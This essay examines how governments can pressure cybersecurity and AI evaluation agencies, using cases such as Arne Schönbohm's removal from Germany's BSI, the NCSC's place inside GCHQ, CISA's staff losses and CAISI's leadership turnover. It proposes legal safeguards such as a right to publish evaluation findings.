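A government that can dismiss an incident board can also pressure the agencies that test products and warn about them. Suppose an AI evaluation body finds that a new model can break into hospital computers, just as the model's developer is about to announce a large investment in the country. A minister who dislikes the finding could replace the head of the body, order its staff to test something else, cut its budget or stop it from publishing. An intelligence service might want the finding kept secret so that it could use the model for its own break-ins.

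Independence has five parts: who can appoint and dismiss the head, who can give instructions, who controls the money, who decides what to publish, and how separate the body is from the intelligence services. An institution can do well on one and badly on another. For example, the NCSC is part of an intelligence agency but has changed leaders smoothly, while CISA is not part of one and has had repeated leadership upheavals.

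### The BSI and surveillance software

Germany's Interior Ministry supervises the BSI's technical work, staff and legal compliance. It also oversees the federal police, the Federal Criminal Police Office and the domestic intelligence service, which sometimes use unpatched flaws to get into suspects' devices. *Die „Unabhängigkeit“ des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik* (Herpig, 2020) points out that a single department of the ministry handled much of this work and also supervised the BSI. The head of that department could therefore have to choose between helping a police investigation and keeping everyone's phones secure.

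Critics of this arrangement often cite a case involving the Federal Criminal Police Office, which was developing a program to search suspects' computers secretly. Meister (2015), in *Geheime Kommunikation*, an article on the news site netzpolitik.org, published internal messages about the program. The BSI had publicly denied any cooperation, but according to the messages it had helped to write the program and contributed source code.

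The BSI may only have made the program harder for criminals and foreign spies to hijack, which Herpig calls the charitable reading. Even if that reading is correct, the false denial did harm, because a researcher who reports a flaw to the BSI cannot see what happens to it and has to rely on the agency's word. By 2020 the agency was also denying that it had ever passed flaws to other authorities for offensive use.

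### The removal of Arne Schönbohm

On 7 October 2022, a satirical programme on the public broadcaster ZDF suggested that the BSI's president, Arne Schönbohm, was too close to Russian intelligence. Schönbohm had once led an association whose members included Protelion, a security company with Russian connections. A month before the broadcast, he had spoken at the association's tenth anniversary with the Interior Ministry's permission.

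*Abberufung und Versetzung des früheren Präsidenten*, the federal government's 2023 reply to questions from MPs, confirms that the ministry took over the BSI's press work on the matter. Schönbohm asked for a disciplinary inquiry against himself to clear his name. The next day, 18 October, the ministry barred him from his duties, partly, it said, for his own protection. On 1 January 2023 it made him head of the government's training academy.

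Newspapers had meanwhile accused the BSI of ignoring warnings about Protelion. The company, then called Infotecs, had applied for a Common Criteria certificate for its encryption software, and in 2019 the domestic intelligence service told the BSI it had concerns. The BSI replied in its *Richtigstellung zur Berichterstattung* (2022), a report to the ministry, that it had stopped work on the application after this warning. When the company revived the application, the BSI asked the ministry for a decision, because by law only the ministry can block a certificate on grounds of security policy. The ministry blocked the certificate, and the BSI rejected the application. The BSI complained that the ministry had done little to counter a serious loss of trust in the whole agency. The government later told MPs that nobody had ever questioned the BSI's reputation.

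Later inquiries mostly favoured Schönbohm, although he got no money.

| Date | Who looked into it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | Interior Ministry | No grounds for disciplinary proceedings, according to press reports that MPs cited |
| Early 2025 | Cologne Administrative Court | Rejected his claim for damages, but thought the ministry had probably protected him too little |
| June 2026 | Munich Higher Regional Court | The suggestion that he had knowingly been in contact with Russian intelligence was untrue; no compensation from ZDF |

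heise online's *Ex-BSI chief Schönbohm fails with lawsuit against Federal Ministry of Interior* explains that the Cologne court could have awarded damages only for a serious violation of his rights. In August 2026 the Bundesregierung (2026) confirmed that the ministry had not finished its inquiry when it suspended him. It added that a suspension is not a punishment and does not require misconduct.

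That is a reasonable defence of the suspension. Russia had invaded Ukraine eight months earlier, and a cybersecurity agency could hardly ignore a suspicion of this kind about its president. The permanent transfer is much harder to defend. The ministry first held talks with Schönbohm's eventual successor, Claudia Plattner, on 23 November 2022, about five months before it reportedly told his lawyers that it had found nothing. The minister chose Plattner without advertising the post, and nobody had to consult the BSI's vice-president.

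The silence also did harm. Schönbohm complained in court that the ministry had forbidden him and the BSI to rebut the accusations publicly, according to heise online's *Magazin Royale*. The BSI had an account of the certification case ready six days after the broadcast. If it had published that account, journalists could at least have compared it with the intelligence service's version.

### What became of the promised independence

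The coalition that took office in 2021 had promised to make the BSI more independent. In April 2022 the Interior Ministry (2022) told a member of the public that it was not treating strengthening the BSI as a single project. Schönbohm had been a career official, so the minister could not just retire him. She had to find him an equivalent job, and the government had to ask parliament to raise the pay grade of the academy's head. A 2023 law then reduced the BSI's independence by making its president a political official, whom the government can retire at any time.

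The bill's explanation, printed by the Deutscher Bundestag, cited the growing political importance of cybersecurity as the reason for making the BSI's president easier to dismiss. *Unabhängigkeit des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik (BSI)* (2024), by the German digital policy association D64, objected that this contradicted the coalition's own promise. The objection is hard to dispute. A more important agency may need closer political attention, but ministers could already instruct the BSI, and the new law mainly let them remove its president without finding that person another job.

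In 2025, MPs from the Left party asked the German government for its view on reforms including moving the BSI to the new digital ministry, ending the BSI's support for the security services, and reversing the 2023 change. The government replied that it does not comment on hypothetical questions (Bundesregierung, *Risiken für die IT-Sicherheit*, 2025).

### The NCSC inside GCHQ

British ministers have never removed a head of the NCSC in this way. The centre's main problem is its parent, GCHQ, which also gives it much of its value. In October 2018, for example, the NCSC publicly blamed Russian military intelligence for a series of cyberattacks, including one on the World Anti-Doping Agency. A civilian agency could have studied the malicious software, but it would have been much less likely to learn who sent it. GCHQ's spies also know from their own work which defences are hard to get past.

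Outsiders, however, cannot check conclusions that rest on secret intelligence. British freedom of information law does not apply to GCHQ, which includes the NCSC, so the journalists who used such a law to obtain the BSI's Kaspersky documents could not have done the same in Britain. A company that reports a flaw to the NCSC also has to trust that the rest of GCHQ will not exploit the flaw before the company can repair it.

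There is little evidence on how many people avoid the NCSC because it is part of GCHQ. Widespread use of the NCSC's services suggests that most British organisations do not mind. Foreign companies and security researchers have more reason for concern, but the NCSC's statistics do not include those who decide not to contact it.

An AI evaluation body can gain some of GCHQ's expertise by recruiting its staff, while remaining formally separate from it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that AISI's interim director was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ. But if a body recruits many of its leaders from an intelligence agency, developers may stop seeing the two as separate.

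### CISA after Chris Krebs

CISA's first director, Chris Krebs, lost his job over an accurate statement. In November 2020, CISA joined election officials in calling that month's presidential election "the most secure in American history". President Trump, who was claiming that he had lost because of fraud, dismissed Krebs on Twitter five days later. In April 2025, Trump revoked Krebs's security clearance and ordered an investigation into his time at CISA.

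The dispute seems to have affected the whole agency. In Axios's *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, an anonymous source said that Trump thinks of Krebs when he hears "CISA", whereas the agency spends most of its effort on things like power grids and water utilities. One person's account of the president's thoughts is weak evidence. The administration said it wanted to return CISA to its core mission, and CISA did end funding for outside election security programmes.

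By mid-2025, nearly 1,000 people, about a third of CISA's workforce, had left or been removed from active service. The government reportedly moved some staff to immigration offices, according to Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency*. In March 2026 CISA announced plans to hire more than 300 people, which would replace less than a third of those who had gone. The administration's 2027 budget proposal would cut about $707 million from the agency. It would eliminate 766 posts according to Axios, or nearly 900 according to Democrats in Congress.

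In their August letter, published by the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026), the Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office to find out how the losses had affected CISA's services. Nobody has measured this properly. Former officials say that the agency does less, and The Record's *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* mentions complaints from industry and local governments about slower responses. CISA reports that it supported more than 4,000 victims of cyber incidents in 2025, but its figures do not show how many it would have helped with a full staff.

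As of August 2026, CISA had been without a confirmed director since Jen Easterly left in January 2025. The Senate did not take up Trump's first nomination of Sean Plankey. Trump nominated him again in January 2026, but Plankey later withdrew. The administration removed one acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, in February after a series of scandals. The homeland security secretary has said that rebuilding CISA's workforce will take about a year once the Senate confirms a new director, so the vacancy is also delaying that work.

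### What CISA's statute protected

Congress created CISA by statute, which makes it a useful test of whether a statute would protect an AI evaluation body. Only an act of Congress can abolish CISA, whereas the Department of Homeland Security ended the Cyber Safety Review Board's work with a memo. CISA also kept its power to give orders to federal agencies.

The statute did not protect CISA's staff. Congress decides how much the agency may spend, but the administration cut the workforce through buyouts, early retirement and layoffs without changing the law. The requirement for Senate confirmation is meant to keep unsuitable people out, but when the Senate confirms nobody, the agency gets temporary leaders whom the administration can replace at will.

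A statute also cannot make a president ask an agency for advice. When Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in Washington in the spring of 2026, CISA did not get early access to it even though other agencies did, according to Axios, and CISA had little influence on the government's response.

### CAISI's directors and the White House

CAISI has less protection than CISA and has been even less stable. When the Trump administration dropped "Safety" from its name in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security". In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, as director, then replaced him with Chris Fall. Accounts differ on whether Burns had started. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he was still going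 through the formalities, while Transformer reports that the White House removed him on his fourth day.

Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon. Burns would have been evaluating his recent employer, which was a legitimate concern, but the government could have dealt with it by keeping him out of decisions about Anthropic.

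Fall left as director of CAISI after three months. Johnson, in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*, reports that NIST director Arvind Raman took over as acting head. The Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News on 8 November, that CAISI still had no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

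According to an earlier Reuters report, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the administration planned to put three senior CAISI officials under Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help run the centre about six months before. Cairncross's office was also responsible for AISI's temporary loss of early access. Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy, so CAISI's work may also move closer to the intelligence services.

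Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Defenders reply that CAISI might gain influence and money, and a White House official cited problems in coordinating with the Commerce Department. The defenders have a point about influence, since politicians can ignore an evaluator that keeps its distance from them. Transformer reports that CAISI tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government's ban took it offline in June, but that the results seem to have had little effect on the decision.

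But CAISI had stopped publishing its reports before the plan to move its officials became known. If its staff work for the White House and publish nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether they have gained influence or merely lost their independence. An informal reporting line makes this worse because Congress cannot easily question an unwritten arrangement.

### AISI and the German company proposal

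AISI is part of a ministry and is also close to the government's leaders. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser too, and ministers can redirect the institute without asking Parliament. When they renamed it in 2025, they announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Elected politicians are entitled to set such priorities, but a future minister could use the same authority to drop research on a danger that a favoured company found embarrassing.

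So far, the arrangement has worked better than the American one. AISI's staff are civil servants, and British law requires the civil service to recruit on merit. Transformer notes that OpenAI and Anthropic credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities in their recent models and CAISI with none. AISI also has far more money, even after a loan raised CAISI's budget to about $15 million this year, so independence is probably not the main reason for the difference. AISI has mostly had governments that wanted it to succeed, and nobody knows how well it would survive a hostile one.

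The government would keep much of its control over Germany's DE-AISI if the institute were a state-owned company, as Pralle and colleagues propose, rather than an office in a ministry. As the only shareholder, the government would appoint the executive director, could give instructions and would have extensive rights to information. German company law also lets shareholders dismiss a managing director at any time unless the company's articles say otherwise.

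However, the articles could help by allowing dismissal only for an important reason, which the law permits, and by ruling out instructions about test results. Without such clauses, the company form would exempt DE-AISI from civil service pay rules but give it almost no protection from a minister.

### Scoring the six institutions

In this table, "low" means that the government can largely do as it likes, "medium" means that a law, a custom or another institution constrains it, and "high" means that interference would be difficult. In the last column, "high" means few ties to intelligence services. The scores are judgments, and some could reasonably be one step higher or lower.

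| | Head | Instructions | Money | Publication | Distance from intelligence services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSI | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| NCSC | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| CISA | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| AISI | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| CAISI | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| DE-AISI | Undecided | Low | Undecided | Undecided | Medium |

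AISI is the richest of the AI bodies, but it scores low for money. The score measures how easily a government could take the money away, and AISI has no law of its own to prevent this. The BSI gets a medium score for publication because the law lets it warn the public about products, but the ministry took over its press work when the BSI most needed to speak.

### Which remedies would have helped

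The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee approved in June, would give CAISI a basis in law and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. A broader draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would move it elsewhere in the Commerce Department and have it license private auditors of AI models. According to Transformer, some members of Congress have considered putting CAISI outside the Commerce Department, for example in the Department of Energy, because Commerce's job of promoting business may conflict with CAISI's work on safety.

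CISA's experience suggests that the wording of such a law matters more than its existence. A law that only allows CAISI to test models and publish results would leave the administration free to stop both. If the law instead required CAISI to publish a summary of every evaluation within 90 days, leaving out dangerous details, Congress and the courts could enforce that requirement. The law could also name a senior career official to run the centre whenever the director's post is empty.

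A fixed term would have helped Krebs only if the law had also limited the reasons for dismissing him. Even such a limit may not be enough in the United States, as Trump's removal of the transport safety board's vice-chair suggests. A fixed term would not have kept Fall, who reportedly resigned. In Germany, a narrower rule would have dealt with the worst part of the Schönbohm case by letting the minister suspend a president under suspicion but not appoint a successor until the inquiry was over.

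Multi-year funding protects an agency against late budgets and sudden changes of priority. It would let an evaluator sign a three-year contract for computing power or offer a researcher a secure job. But CISA lost a third of its staff mainly because the administration wanted a smaller agency, and an administration with that aim can leave money unspent. A budget law would therefore also have to require the agency to keep a minimum number of technical staff.

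Of these remedies, a right to publish seems to offer the most benefit for the effort required. The head of the evaluation body could send each report to the minister, who would have 30 days to object in writing on security grounds. A committee of the legislature would then see the report and any objection. This would have let the BSI defend itself in 2022 and forced the White House to give a reason for stopping CAISI's reports. It would not reveal evaluations that the body avoided because it feared the minister's reaction.

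An outside board could look for those omissions by comparing the body's plans with what it tested. Such a board could also have examined the accusations against Schönbohm independently of the ministry that was deciding his future. Its members would also need protection from dismissal. The legislature could appoint some members, and outside scientific academies could appoint the rest.

### The democratic objection

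Unlike a government, the head of an independent agency cannot be removed by voters. If the BSI had issued its Kaspersky warning without a minister above it, nobody answerable to parliament would have been responsible for giving the company three hours to reply. Independent experts can also be wrong, become too friendly with the companies they examine, or put their own interests ahead of the public's. An elected government that promised voters faster AI development has a fair claim to decide how much risk the country should accept.

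This objection is convincing when applied to decisions, because ministers should be able to set an evaluator's budget and general priorities, and to allow a model that the evaluator considers risky. It is much weaker when applied to findings. Winning an election does not help anyone judge whether a model can break into a hospital's computers, and voters cannot hold a minister responsible for taking a risk if the minister has hidden the evidence.

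German certification law already separates technical testing from political decisions. The BSI tests a product, and the Interior Ministry can refuse the certificate for reasons of security policy, but the ministry has to make that decision itself, as it did with Infotecs. A law on AI evaluation could similarly let a minister ban a model that had passed its tests or permit one that had failed, but require the minister to sign the decision and publish it alongside the evaluator's summary.
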